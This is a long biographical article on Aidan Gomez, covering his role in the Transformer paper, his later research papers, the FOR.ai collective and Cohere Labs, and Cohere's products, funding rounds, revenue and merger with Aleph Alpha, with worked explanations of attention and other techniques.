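# Aidan Gomez: Transformer coauthor and chief executive of Cohere

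## Toronto, Google Brain and the Transformer paper

Aidan Gomez is a British-Canadian computer scientist and the chief executive of Cohere, a Toronto company he co-founded in 2019 that builds AI models for businesses. In 2017, as an undergraduate intern at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, he co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) with seven other researchers. The paper introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict and generate text.

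### Translation before 2017

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, the network makes a prediction on an example, then the training program calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and shifts each one slightly to reduce it. Networks that handle text first turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector, and do all later calculations on the vectors.

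Most of the leading translation systems before 2017 were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary, the hidden state, at each word. One such network (the encoder) reads the source sentence and another (the decoder) writes the translation. By the end of a long sentence, the summary has lost much of the beginning. Recurrent networks are also slow to train. The tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that each summary depends on the one before it, so extra processors cannot share the work within a sentence, and training time grows in proportion to the sentence's length.

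Attention updates each word's representation with a weighted mix of information from other words, however far away they are. It had already reduced the loss of information from earlier words in recurrent networks. But researchers had nearly always added it to these networks rather than using it alone, so the bottleneck of processing words one at a time remained. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer, which kept attention and removed recurrence.

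### The degree and the internship

Gomez earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics at the University of Toronto. In his curriculum vitae, he describes it as an honours degree with distinction, class of 2018, and himself as a student of Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher there. He interned in Vancouver in 2015, working on an iPhone app that matched live piano playing to sheet music, and at Microsoft in 2016.

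In 2017 Gomez took a semester off to work at Google Brain. The University of Toronto news article *Making an impact* reported this in June of that year, while he was still there. His curriculum vitae gives the location as Mountain View, California, and names his mentor as Łukasz Kaiser, a senior researcher at Google. The story of how he got the job as an undergraduate comes mainly from his own later account. The notes to a podcast interview, FirstMark's *Inside the Paper That Changed AI Forever* (2025), attribute it to a cold email and "a lucky administrative mistake," since Google intended such internships for doctoral students.

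The Transformer does not seem to have been Gomez's main assignment during this internship. In listing his work there, he puts a model that solves several tasks at once before his work on translation models that use attention.

### How the Transformer works

Gomez described attention as a "soft lookup" in a 2023 Weights & Biases interview, *Aidan Gomez*. A soft lookup fetches a weighted blend of many entries in a table, whereas an ordinary lookup fetches just one.

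The network multiplies each word's vector by three tables of learned parameters and so gets three new vectors per word. The query plays the part of the search term, the key is the label on an entry, and the value is the content of the entry. To update one word, the network compares that word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values of a whole sentence stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the entire operation is

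Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

where d_k is the number of entries in each key.

In this example, the network is updating the word "it" in the sentence "The dog dropped the ball because it was tired". To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses only three other words, with invented vectors and d_k = 4. The query for "it" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
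|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| ball | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| because | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (5, 5) |

The third column gives the dot products, calculated by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The softmax function produces the weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so "dog" gets 7.389/11.107, or 0.665. The weighted average of the values is then (7.10, 2.90). Most of the information passed to "it" comes from "dog". The model learns this weighting as training adjusts the parameters that produce the queries and keys.

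The scores are divided by √d_k because dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors. Without the division, the scores in the example would be 4, 2 and 0, and "dog" would take 87% of the weight instead of 67%. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that with long vectors the softmax would put almost all the weight on one word, so that small changes in the parameters would have hardly any effect and learning would stall. Their keys had 64 entries, so they divided by 8.

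A single weighted average can mix words in only one way, so the model runs eight in parallel. Each one, called a head, has its own learned parameters, and the model joins their results. In tests on English-to-German translation, a single head scored 0.9 points worse than the best setting, and 32 heads also did worse than eight.

Attention on its own doesn't account for word order, because a weighted average stays the same when the words are shuffled. Gomez and his coauthors fixed this by adding sine and cosine values to each word's vector based on the word's position. After each attention step, a small ordinary network processes every position separately. The encoder and decoder each have six such layers.

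The speed gain comes in training, when the network already has the complete human translation and can practise predicting every word of it simultaneously. To keep the network from using later words in a prediction, a mask sets their scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. A recurrent layer needs as many consecutive steps as the sentence has words, while an attention layer needs a fixed number and relies on large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do very well. When the finished model translates, it still writes one word after another.

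The drawback is that attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. This hardly matters for single sentences. According to the formulas in "Attention Is All You Need", an attention layer using vectors of 512 entries needs roughly a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-word text. Gomez said in the 2023 interview that this quadratic growth was "a huge problem" and might eventually push the field away from Transformers.

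### What the paper reported in 2017

"Attention Is All You Need" tested the Transformer on two standard translation tasks using BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's output matches human reference translations. On English to German, the larger of the paper's two models scored 28.4, compared with 26.36 for the best earlier system, an ensemble of several models.

"Attention Is All You Need" gives two English-to-French scores: 41.8 in the abstract and the results table, and 41.0 in the text of the results section. Both are higher than the best earlier single model's 40.56, and the authors claimed no more than that. Only 41.8 is higher than the best ensemble's 41.29.

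Training the larger model took three and a half days on eight GPUs, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations by the authors' estimate. They estimated that the best French ensemble had taken 1.2 × 10²¹, some fifty times as many. One earlier single model for German had used less than half as many operations as the large Transformer, though it scored only 25.16. The strongest evidence for efficiency is the small Transformer, which trained in twelve hours and still beat every earlier German result with 27.3, although its French score of 38.1 was below those of all the earlier systems in the comparison.

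A four-layer version also learned, with little tuning, to draw grammatical trees of English sentences. It came close to the best specialised parsers, a hint that the design could do more than translate.

### Gomez's share

According to a note on the first page, all eight authors contributed equally and are listed in random order, so Gomez's place as sixth name does not reflect the size of his contribution. The note also lists individual contributions. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, which relates the words of a single text to one another. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first Transformer models. Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the method of representing word positions. Niki Parmar built and tested many variants of the model, and Llion Jones wrote the initial code and tried out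 new variants.

"Attention Is All You Need" describes Kaiser's and Gomez's work in a single sentence of its contribution note. The two "spent countless long days designing various parts of and implementing tensor2tensor", the Google Brain software library in which the team implemented and released the Transformer. The note credits the library, which replaced the team's earlier code, with greatly improving results and "massively accelerating our research". The paper doesn't compare the old code with the new, so the improvement can't be quantified.

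Gomez's documented contribution is engineering, and the central ideas are credited to others. Gomez does not dispute this. He told Weights & Biases that he and Kaiser had built the platform and, early in the internship, convinced Shazeer, Uszkoreit, Vaswani and Parmar to train their models on it. He called the paper a team effort and credited Shazeer and Uszkoreit with driving it. The engineering mattered because the Transformer's main selling point was fast training, which required fast software, and because a good platform helps a team that is trying dozens of variants test more of them.

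Gomez lists himself as one of Tensor2Tensor's six initial authors, and his publication list includes a later paper on the library with thirteen authors. According to *YANMTT* (2021), a paper describing another translation toolkit, active development of Tensor2Tensor had by then ended in favour of a successor, Trax.

By his own account, Gomez did not foresee what the Transformer would lead to. In *Was Linguistic AI Created by Accident*, Stephen Marche recounts a conversation at three in the morning near the end of the project, when Gomez was twenty. Vaswani predicted that the work would be a huge deal, and Gomez replied, "It's just machine translation." In 2023 Gomez told TIME that he would be lying if he claimed "any appreciation for what was to come", and that those closest to the work were concentrating on good translation. He later said in NBC San Diego's *Aidan Gomez helped invent the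 transformer at Google* that nobody then in the field could have foreseen today's capabilities, some of which he had expected to take perhaps forty years.

That last claim is a bit strong, given that Vaswani was in the room saying otherwise, although expecting something big is much less than foreseeing what the models can now do. The claim also partly conflicts with the 2023 interview, where Gomez spoke of the team's bet that the design would scale to thousands of processors, though the models in the paper were trained on eight. The paper does state plans to extend the Transformer to images, audio and video, which suggests that at least some of the authors were thinking beyond translation.

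### One network for eight tasks

The project at the top of Gomez's list for the internship was published in the same month as the Transformer paper. In *One Model To Learn Them All*, Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues (2017) trained a single network on eight tasks at once: recognising speech, classifying ImageNet photographs, captioning images, parsing English grammar, and translating in both directions between English and German and between English and French. Small entry networks, one for each type of data, converted sound, pictures or text into a common format. A large shared body did most of the computing, and a command such as "To-English" set the kind of output.

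To see whether the tasks helped or hindered each other, the authors trained the same design on single tasks and compared accuracy:

| Task | Trained on all eight | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 66% | 67% |
| English to German | 72% | 71% |
| Speech | 41% | 23% |
| Parsing | 98% | 97% |

Gomez described these results to the University of Toronto as a "symbiosis" between the tasks that considerably improved overall performance. He said that even unrelated tasks, such as parsing and image classification, would both get notably better when trained together.

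The results support half of this claim. Surprisingly, parsing improved when the network also learned to classify ImageNet pictures. The share of sentences with a completely correct tree rose from 11.7% to 12.7%, and to 14.5% with all eight tasks. But ImageNet accuracy fell by a percentage point in joint training, and the paper reports no test of whether parsing alone helps it. The abstract is more careful than the interview: joint training greatly helps tasks with little data and slightly worsens those with plenty, if it affects them at all.

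Some of the large gain in speech may come from the size of the network, since the joint model could draw on a pool of 240 specialised sub-networks and the single-task models on only 60. None of the results were close to those of the best systems of the day. On English to German, the joint model scored 21.2 BLEU against a record of 26.0, a gap that Kaiser and colleagues attributed partly to a lack of tuning. They did establish that one set of parameters can handle very different tasks without a collapse in performance, which Gomez said had been their worry at the start.

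The Transformer paper came out in June 2017, before Gomez began his doctorate at Oxford in 2018. It lists his affiliation as the University of Toronto and notes that he did the work at Google Brain, and the university's article from that month calls him an undergraduate. OATML, his research group at Oxford, confirms the 2018 start date on its page *Aidan Gomez*. Some biographical accounts wrongly date the paper to his doctoral years.

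### Trading computation for memory

*The Reversible Residual Network*, Gomez's other notable paper of 2017, came from Toronto, not Google. It addressed the practical problem of deep networks running out of memory during training. Gomez and Mengye Ren were equal first authors, and their coauthors were Raquel Urtasun and Grosse, Gomez's supervisor.

Each training step runs through a network twice. The forward pass computes each layer's output from the one before. The backward pass goes from the last layer to the first to work out how to change the parameters, and it needs those outputs again. The usual solution is to store them, so a network with twice as many layers needs about twice as much memory for them. Gomez and his coauthors proposed storing almost none of them and recomputing each layer's input from its output during the backward pass.

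In an ordinary residual network, the standard design for image recognition at the time, a block's input cannot generally be recovered from its output. Each block computes y = x + F(x), where F is a small neural network. If F squared its input, for example, an output of 6 could have come from either x = 2 (2 + 4) or x = −3 (−3 + 9).

The reversible version splits the input into two halves, x1 and x2, and computes

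y1 = x1 + F(x2)

y2 = x2 + G(y1)

Let F square its input again, let G double its input, and start from x1 = 3 and x2 = 2. Then y1 = 3 + 4 = 7 and y2 = 2 + 14 = 16. To go back, use the same functions and subtract:

x2 = y2 − G(y1) = 16 − 14 = 2

x1 = y1 − F(x2) = 7 − 4 = 3

Both halves come back exactly, without undoing the squaring. F and G can be any functions, because the backward pass only runs them forwards, on a half it already has.

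The memory needed for the reversible layers therefore does not depend on the number of layers. In one implementation, each GPU could process 128 ImageNet images at a time, compared with 32 for the original residual network. The reversible network's error rate on ImageNet was 23.10%, compared with 23.01% for an ordinary network of about the same size, and it was no more than half a percentage point worse in any of the tests.

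The recomputation slows training. In theory it adds about 33% to the number of operations, but Gomez and colleagues found that the overhead on real GPUs was closer to 50%, and with their simpler implementation each training step took up to twice as long. Layers that shrink the image discard information, so their inputs still have to be kept in memory. Rounding errors also build up slightly as the network reconstructs one layer after another, though the researchers saw no meaningful effect on the final results. As a demonstration, they trained a 600-layer network on a single GPU, but it ran far too slowly to be practical.

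## FOR.ai and the Oxford doctorate

In 2017 Gomez and a few friends in Toronto also started FOR.ai, a research collective meant to connect beginners in machine learning with experienced researchers. Its first team was Gomez, Ivan Zhang, Sheldon Huang, Bryan Li and Muhammad Osama. The University of Toronto's *Cracking the code* describes them all as undergraduates, but Zhang, who later co-founded Cohere, had probably left the university by then. The university's 2021 article *Startup launched by U of T alumni helps companies' computers talk* gives his years there as 2014 to 2016.

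Accounts differ on who founded the group. OATML credits Gomez, while the C.D. Howe Institute's short biography *Ivan Zhang* credits Zhang and lists Gomez as a collaborator. Cohere Labs, the group's successor, counts both among several co-founders, which seems the safest version.

FOR.ai had no lab of its own, so it relied on others for supervision and computing. Grosse and Kaiser, who had already worked with Gomez, mentored the team. AI Grant, a new non-profit, gave selected projects nearly $50,000 worth of cloud computing from Google and others. Gomez and Zhang wrote a small software package to manage the rented machines automatically. The team was still partly connected to the university. The five gave its computer science department as their affiliation on their first paper, and Gomez lists the same work on his CV as an internship with Grosse in the university's machine learning group.

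### CipherGAN

The team's first project was to crack ciphers without seeing any solved messages. A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of three, "attack" becomes "DWWDFN". Counting letters is usually enough to break it, because the most common letter in a long message probably stands for "e". The Vigenère cipher varies the shift according to a repeating key. With the key 345, "attack" becomes "DXYDGP". Simple counting no longer works because the same letter can be encrypted in different ways, as the two t's are here.

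Gomez, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Cipher Cracking Using Discrete GANs*, trained their system, CipherGAN, on ordinary English sentences and a separate set of enciphered ones, without ever pairing a sentence with its own encryption. They were mainly interested in translating between languages without translated examples, since one can treat a foreign language as an encryption of English. They did not expect to break modern encryption this way.

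CipherGAN adapts CycleGAN, a system that converts one kind of picture into another, such as horses into zebras. One network, the generator F, turns plain text into cipher text, and a second generator, G, does the reverse. Each generator is trained alongside a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the generator's output from real samples, while the generator learns to produce output that the discriminator classifies as real. This would not be enough for correct decryption, because G could produce fluent English unrelated to the message. Training therefore also penalises the generators when a round trip changes the text, so that G(F(x)) differs from the plain text x, or F(G(y)) from the cipher text y.

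This method is harder to apply to text than to pictures because letters are discrete. In an alphabet of three letters, the real letter "a" is (1, 0, 0), while a generator produces probabilities such as (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Rounding would give the right letter but block training, since a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the rounded output the same. Without rounding, the discriminator can identify generated text by its fractions alone, so it learns nothing about English and gives the generator no useful guidance.

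Gomez and colleagues had the discriminators compare learned vectors instead. Each letter has a vector, and the generator's probabilities determine a blend of these vectors. Training keeps changing the vectors slightly, so a real letter occupies a small region rather than a fixed point, and a good imitation can fall inside that region. They also penalized discriminators whose scores changed too abruptly, which made training reliable. Without the penalty, about three in four runs had failed.

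The tests used the Brown corpus, a collection of over a million words of English, and enciphered either characters or whole words from a list of the most common ones. The table gives the share that CipherGAN decoded correctly:

| Cipher | 10 words | 200 words | 58 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 100% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Vigenère | 99.7% | 75.7% | 99.0% |

Gomez told the university that accuracy was above 95%, which is true of every test except the hardest. Simple frequency counting was 80.9% accurate on the shift cipher with 58 characters, but only 9.6% accurate on the Vigenère version. CipherGAN is difficult to compare with earlier code-breaking programs. Many of those had to work from short messages, whereas CipherGAN had an unlimited supply of cipher text, and its Vigenère tests used a single key of three elements. But the earlier work used alphabets of about 26 characters.

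Later in the year, *Adversarial Text Generation via Feature-Mover's Distance* (2018) reported 77.2% on the 200-word Vigenère test, with the same architecture but a different training objective for the discriminator. The gain was small, but the paper shows that other researchers had taken up the problem.

### Targeted dropout

Gomez and Zhang next worked with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, his Google Brain colleague Kevin Swersky, and Yarin Gal of Oxford. The five presented targeted dropout at a workshop in 2018. *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout* (2019) described the method at greater length and had two more FOR.ai members as coauthors.

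Large networks are easier to train than small ones but need more storage and computation. One remedy, pruning, is to train a large network and then delete the weights (the parameters that multiply the signals passing through it) that are closest to zero. But small weights can matter a great deal in combination, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent this.

Dropout, an older technique, switches off random parts of a network at each training step so that the rest learns to work without them. Targeted dropout concentrates on the weights that pruning would later delete. At each step, it selects the smallest weights, a fraction γ of the total, and switches each off with probability α. In a network of 1,000 weights with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.75, 900 weights are candidates and about 675 of them are off at any one step. Because the choice is random, a small weight that proves useful can still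 grow and leave the candidates.

With those settings, an image-recognition network gave these accuracies on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

| Weights deleted | Ordinary training | Targeted dropout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| 50% | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 32.0% | 92.5% |
| 90% | 14.6% | 92.5% |

Guessing would be 10% accurate. Targeted dropout lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at the start, but the researchers could then delete nine out of ten weights with almost no further loss.

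The introduction to the 2019 paper also reports 99% sparsity, with only one weight in a hundred remaining, for a drop in accuracy of less than 4%. The paper's results don't support this. A variant that raises γ and α gradually during training scored 87.0% in one experiment and 88.8% in another, about five to seven points below the ordinary unpruned network.

Deleting 90% of the weights at random before training, a much cruder method, still gave 90.7% accuracy, against 92.5% for the gradual variant of targeted dropout. At 99% the gap was eight points, so targeted dropout helps mainly at extreme sparsity.

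On harder tasks, pruning reduced performance sooner. On ImageNet, deleting 20% of the network's units, along with all their weights, reduced accuracy from 74.3% to 59.4%, though an ordinary network fell to 1.8%. The team also tried the technique on a Transformer that translated English into German. With 70% of its weights removed, it scored 24.1 BLEU, compared with 8.9 after ordinary training, but at 80% its score fell to 12.4.

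### Oxford and Google

Gomez began his doctorate in 2018 under Gal, who leads OATML, and Yee Whye Teh of Oxford's statistics department. The page *Aidan N. Gomez* from OxCSML, Teh's research group, lists both as his supervisors. Gomez held a Clarendon scholarship, a university award for graduate students.

In May 2019 he also won a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. According to *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019), he was one of eight fellows chosen from more than 175 applicants, who were to share about $2.3 million over five years. The money came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI, and the selection criteria included an interest in AI's long-term effects. His profile there gives his technical aim as scaling single networks "towards trillions of parameters, and hundreds of tasks", whereas his 2017 model had handled eight tasks.

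He kept working for Google at the same time. In 2018 he interned with Hinton in Toronto, working on distillation, which means training one network to reproduce what another has learned. He then became a student researcher at Google Brain in London with Uszkoreit, his Transformer coauthor, and Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research. The dates of the London post are uncertain. Gomez's curriculum vitae seems to put its start in 2018, while LittleSis, a crowd-sourced database, gives February to September 2019. Open Philanthropy's profile shows him still there in May 2019.

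### Interlocking backpropagation

Dean also coauthored *Interlocking Backpropagation* (2020), the doctoral paper that best fits Gomez's stated aim. In it, Gomez, Oscar Key and their colleagues looked for a faster way to train networks too large for one processor. Gomez and Key were joint first authors, and three of the others worked at Cohere. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2022.

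The usual approach is to split the network into consecutive parts and put each on its own processor. Each processor then waits while the other parts run the forward pass and the backward pass, which returns the error signal. If the two passes take equally long, a training step on four processors takes eight time slots, and each processor works during only two of them.

Local learning removes the wait. Each part gets a small helper network that predicts the final answer from that part's output, and the part learns from the helper's error without using any signal from later parts. This is faster but less accurate, because an early part learns to produce output that suits its own helper and may discard information that later parts could have used.

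Gomez and colleagues proposed a compromise: the error signal travels back through N parts and then stops. With four parts and N = 2, the first part learns from the error measured after the second, the second from the error after the third, and the third and fourth from the final error. Because the pairs overlap, the final error still influences the first part indirectly. In their timing model, a step takes 2N slots, so N = 2 takes four slots with either four or forty processors.

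They tested whether the overlap mattered by comparing N = 2 with local learning on parts twice as large, which resembles pairing the parts without overlap. The larger parts did better than ordinary local learning but worse than the overlapping pairs. This supports their account of why the method works, although the test used a small network.

On larger image-recognition networks split into four parts, the accuracies were:

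| Dataset | Full error signal | Local learning | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.7% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet | 75.6% | 72.1% | 74.5% | 76.3% |

Gomez and his coauthors were surprised that the compromise sometimes beat training with the full signal. They suggested that measuring extra errors partway through the network might itself help, as it had in an earlier image-recognition design.

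These networks would have fitted on one processor, so the more relevant test was on Transformer language models that needed several. For the same number of training steps, the full error signal gave the best predictions. But with four parts, each step with N = 2 took less than half the time, and when every method had eight days to train, both N = 2 and plain local learning were ahead of the full signal throughout. Each of these configurations was run only once.

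The main weakness is that the training experiments didn't include GPipe, a Google system that already reduced idle time by splitting each batch of examples into smaller pieces so that several processors could work at once. Gomez and colleagues instead used their timing model, fitted to measurements, to estimate that combining their method with GPipe would make steps about 50% faster than GPipe alone on 15 or more processors. Their method also needs more computation in total, since each part runs N backward passes instead of one.

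### Other papers and the degree

OATML lists twelve papers from Gomez's time in the group. He is first or joint first author of two, on targeted dropout and interlocking backpropagation. Several others continue the effort to make training more efficient. SliceOut, for example, is a form of dropout that switches off neighbouring units together, which suits the memory layout of GPUs and made training 10–40% faster.

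The most prominent of the twelve is "Disease variant prediction with deep generative models of evolutionary data", published in *Nature* in 2021. Its model, EVE, uses protein sequences from many species to learn which changes have survived evolution, and from this predicts whether a human genetic variant causes disease. Gomez is fourth of eight authors, and his contribution was technical advice. OATML says that Gal and Pascal Notin led the work with Jonathan Frazer, Mafalda Dias and Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School.

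Biographies often say that Gomez paused his doctorate to launch Cohere in 2019 and received it in 2024. He can't have stopped entirely, because he kept publishing with OATML, the Oxford group, which still called him a doctoral student in November 2021. The group's current page gives his dates as 2018 to 2023 and describes him as a doctoral student in the past tense. An older copy on the computer science department's site still uses the present tense, which may explain why some company biographies do too.

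*Commissioner — Aidan Gomez*, a biography from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, states that he holds an Oxford PhD. He very probably does, but the year is less certain. There seems to be no thesis or graduation record online to confirm it, and the 2024 date appears to be based on a social media post Gomez wrote in May of that year.

### From FOR.ai to Cohere Labs

Many of FOR.ai's original members moved on to doctorates and jobs. In June 2022 Cohere revived the group as Cohere For AI. In *Introducing: Cohere For AI*, Gomez and Zhang described it as a non-profit research lab and community meant to give people a way into machine learning, particularly in regions with few openings. Sara Hooker, a former Google Brain researcher, led it, and Marzieh Fadaee later succeeded her. The lab became Cohere Labs in April 2025.

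Like FOR.ai, the new lab connected newcomers with experienced researchers, but it had a company's backing and a much larger membership. Cohere Labs says its open research community has 4,500 people in 150 countries. It also runs a programme that pairs new researchers with its staff.

Its best-known work is Aya, an openly released language model that covers 101 languages, more than 50 of which earlier models served poorly. Tiny Aya, a newer family of models, handles over 70 languages and is small enough to run on a phone.

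## Building and financing Cohere

Gomez founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019 with Ivan Zhang, his friend from FOR.ai, and Nick Frosst, a Google Brain researcher who had worked with Geoffrey Hinton. All three had attended the University of Toronto. Gomez had helped build the software Google used to train the first Transformers, and he and Zhang had run a research group on rented computers.

Training a large language model was too expensive for most companies, so Cohere would train the models and charge for access. A customer's software would send text to Cohere's models over the internet and get a result back. Cohere raised its first outside money, about US$5 million, in January 2020 from Radical Ventures, a Toronto firm that specialises in AI, and a few other investors.

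Several well-known AI researchers invested in Cohere in 2021, including two who had published with Gomez. Hinton had coauthored the targeted dropout paper with him, and Raquel Urtasun the reversible network paper. They knew his work firsthand, though their experience with him was in research rather than business.

Cohere kept selling to businesses when consumer chatbots became popular. In *Meet Cohere, Canada’s AI ‘underdog’ that could soon be worth $5 billion*, Goldman (2024) presented this as the opposite of OpenAI's approach. Martin Kon, previously YouTube's finance chief, became president in December 2022 and led the sales effort. According to Salesforce Ventures, which owns shares in Cohere, the focus on business products also let the company spend less on training and running its models.

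### What the company sells

Cohere's Command models generate text, while its Embed and Rerank models help users search existing text. Businesses often use them together because a language model has no access to a company's internal documents unless someone supplies them.

Suppose an employee asks, "Can I carry over unused holiday?" The relevant document is headed "Annual leave policy" and never uses the word "holiday", so a keyword search could miss it. An embedding model instead turns each text into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The search program then compares the question's vector with those of the documents. In this example with invented vectors of two entries (real ones have hundreds or more), the question is (0.8, 0.6):

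| Document | Vector | Question · document |
|---|---|---|
| Annual leave policy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Office holiday party | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Server maintenance | (0, −1) | −0.60 |

This is fast, because the company can calculate the document vectors in advance. It is also rough, because each vector reduces a whole passage to one list of numbers. A reranking model therefore takes the best few dozen results and processes each one together with the question, which is slower but more accurate. Command then receives the question and the top passages and writes an answer from them. If the search missed the right document, the answer may still be wrong.

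North, Cohere's product for office workers, combines chat, document search, and AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Royal Bank of Canada worked with Cohere on a version for banking, and Bell Canada uses North internally. Cohere also sells models that transcribe speech, translate, and extract information from documents.

Many of these customers do not want to send confidential documents to an AI company's servers. Cohere therefore also installs its models on a customer's own machines, or in a virtual private cloud, a section of a cloud provider's data centre reserved for one customer. Every step in the holiday example can then happen inside systems that the customer controls. Salesforce Ventures considers Cohere's early work on these private installations one of the main reasons it appeals to large companies. A third option, Model Vault, gives each customer an isolated service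 for running models, which the customer does not have to install.

A private cloud keeps the data away from Cohere and from other customers, but the machines still belong to the cloud provider, which is often American. That matters to governments that want sovereign AI, which a country or organisation can run and control without depending on a foreign provider. They would need their own machines or a domestic data centre, and even then the chips would probably come from Nvidia.

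### The funding rounds

Cohere had raised about US$1.5 billion before its latest round, the Series E, which has a target more than three times as large.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead or main investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Series A | US$40 million | Index Ventures | Not announced |
| February 2022 | Series B | US$125 million | Tiger Global | Not announced |
| June 2023 | Series C | US$270 million | Inovia Capital | About US$2.2 billion |
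| July 2024 | Series D | US$500 million | PSP Investments | US$5.5 billion |
| August 2025 | Growth round | US$500 million | Radical Ventures, Inovia Capital | US$6.8 billion |
| September 2025 | Extension | US$100 million | Business Development Bank of Canada, Nexxus Capital | About US$7 billion |
| October 2026 | Series E | Target: C$7 billion. Received: undisclosed | Schwarz Group | C$35.7 billion if the target is met |

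Cohere (2026) announced only the initial close of the Series E on 29 October. Dina (2026) reported in *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* that the company declined to disclose how much of the C$7 billion investors had committed, though finance chief Francois Chadwick told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". The new investors include the Canadian government, Bell Ventures and Bullhound Capital. Nvidia and Inovia had invested before.

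News reports give two valuations for this round, C$35.7 billion and US$20.5 billion, which don't match at the current exchange rate. Bloomberg converts the Canadian government's C$1.6 billion to US$1.14 billion, a rate of about C$1.40 to the US dollar. At that rate, C$35.7 billion is US$25.4 billion and the C$7 billion target is US$5 billion. Subtracting the target leaves US$20.4 billion, almost exactly the lower valuation. So the US figure is the company's value before the new money, and the Canadian figure includes the whole target, some of which may not have arrived.

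Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, quotes Gomez as saying at the announcement that Canada now has "the largest AI company outside the United States and China". By valuation, Cohere and the French company Mistral are nearly tied. Mistral had raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. That is very roughly US$25 billion, about the same as Cohere's valuation with the full Series E included.

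### Revenue beside valuation

Most of Cohere's published revenue figures are projections from current business. A run rate is recent revenue, often a single month's, scaled up to a year. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of a company's current subscription contracts. For a growing company, both can be well above its revenue over the past twelve months.

Press reports put Cohere's run rate at US$22 million in March 2024 and its annualised revenue at US$100 million in May 2025 and US$150 million that October. By February 2026, annual recurring revenue had reached US$240 million. Most recently, Dina reports that Cohere said annual recurring revenue rose more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026. Growth at that rate from about US$150 million would bring it to around US$400 million, but this estimate mixes annualised revenue with annual recurring revenue.

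The July 2024 valuation of US$5.5 billion was 250 times the run rate reported in March. This ratio is somewhat inflated, since revenue was probably growing in the four months between. PSP Investments' *Cohere raises $500M at $6.8B valuation* confirms the August 2025 valuation of US$6.8 billion, which was 68 times the annualised revenue reported in May. If annual recurring revenue is US$400 million, as estimated, the Series E values Cohere at about 51 times that revenue before the new money and 64 times with it.

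Cohere's revenue has grown much faster than its valuation since 2024, so investors now pay far less for each dollar of revenue. They are still paying for many years of expected growth. Revenue figures don't show how close Cohere is to covering its costs.

Cohere says its customer count grew twentyfold in a year to 300, including RBC, TD Bank, Fujitsu, PwC and the German submarine maker TKMS. That implies about 15 customers a year earlier, when annualised revenue was around US$150 million, an average of about US$10 million each. A few very large contracts could explain this, but the count may also leave out smaller customers who pay for what they use.

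### Aleph Alpha and AISLE

Cohere was valued at about US$7 billion in September 2025. On 24 April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, announced that they would merge, in a deal that reportedly valued the combined company at about US$20 billion.

Aleph Alpha's sales can't account for the difference. CFi.CN reports that the company had less than €1 million in revenue in 2023 and has moved from developing leading models to software that integrates AI into organisations. Cohere gains staff, relationships with European public bodies, and the support of Schwarz Group, a major Aleph Alpha investor that owns the supermarket chain Lidl.

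Schwarz committed US$600 million to Cohere as part of the April plan. CFi.CN's figure of €500 million is probably the same money in euros. The commitment also seems to be part of the Series E, since Dina describes Schwarz as leading that round after committing the US$600 million. Adding it to the round's total would probably count it twice. Schwarz's cloud business, StackIT, is also to provide computing power, which would make the group both a major shareholder and a supplier.

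Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reported the announcement from ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. The combined company will keep the Cohere name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will become a research centre, and Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, will become Cohere's chief operating officer once the deal closes.

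It is uncertain whether Cohere's acquisition of Aleph Alpha has closed. Some accounts date it to April, which is too early, because Cohere wrote in September that the transaction still needed final regulatory approvals. On 29 October it was "in the final steps", according to McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*. A few days later McIntyre (2026), in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*, called the companies "recently merged" but did not mention regulators or a closing date, and may have been referring to the September agreement.

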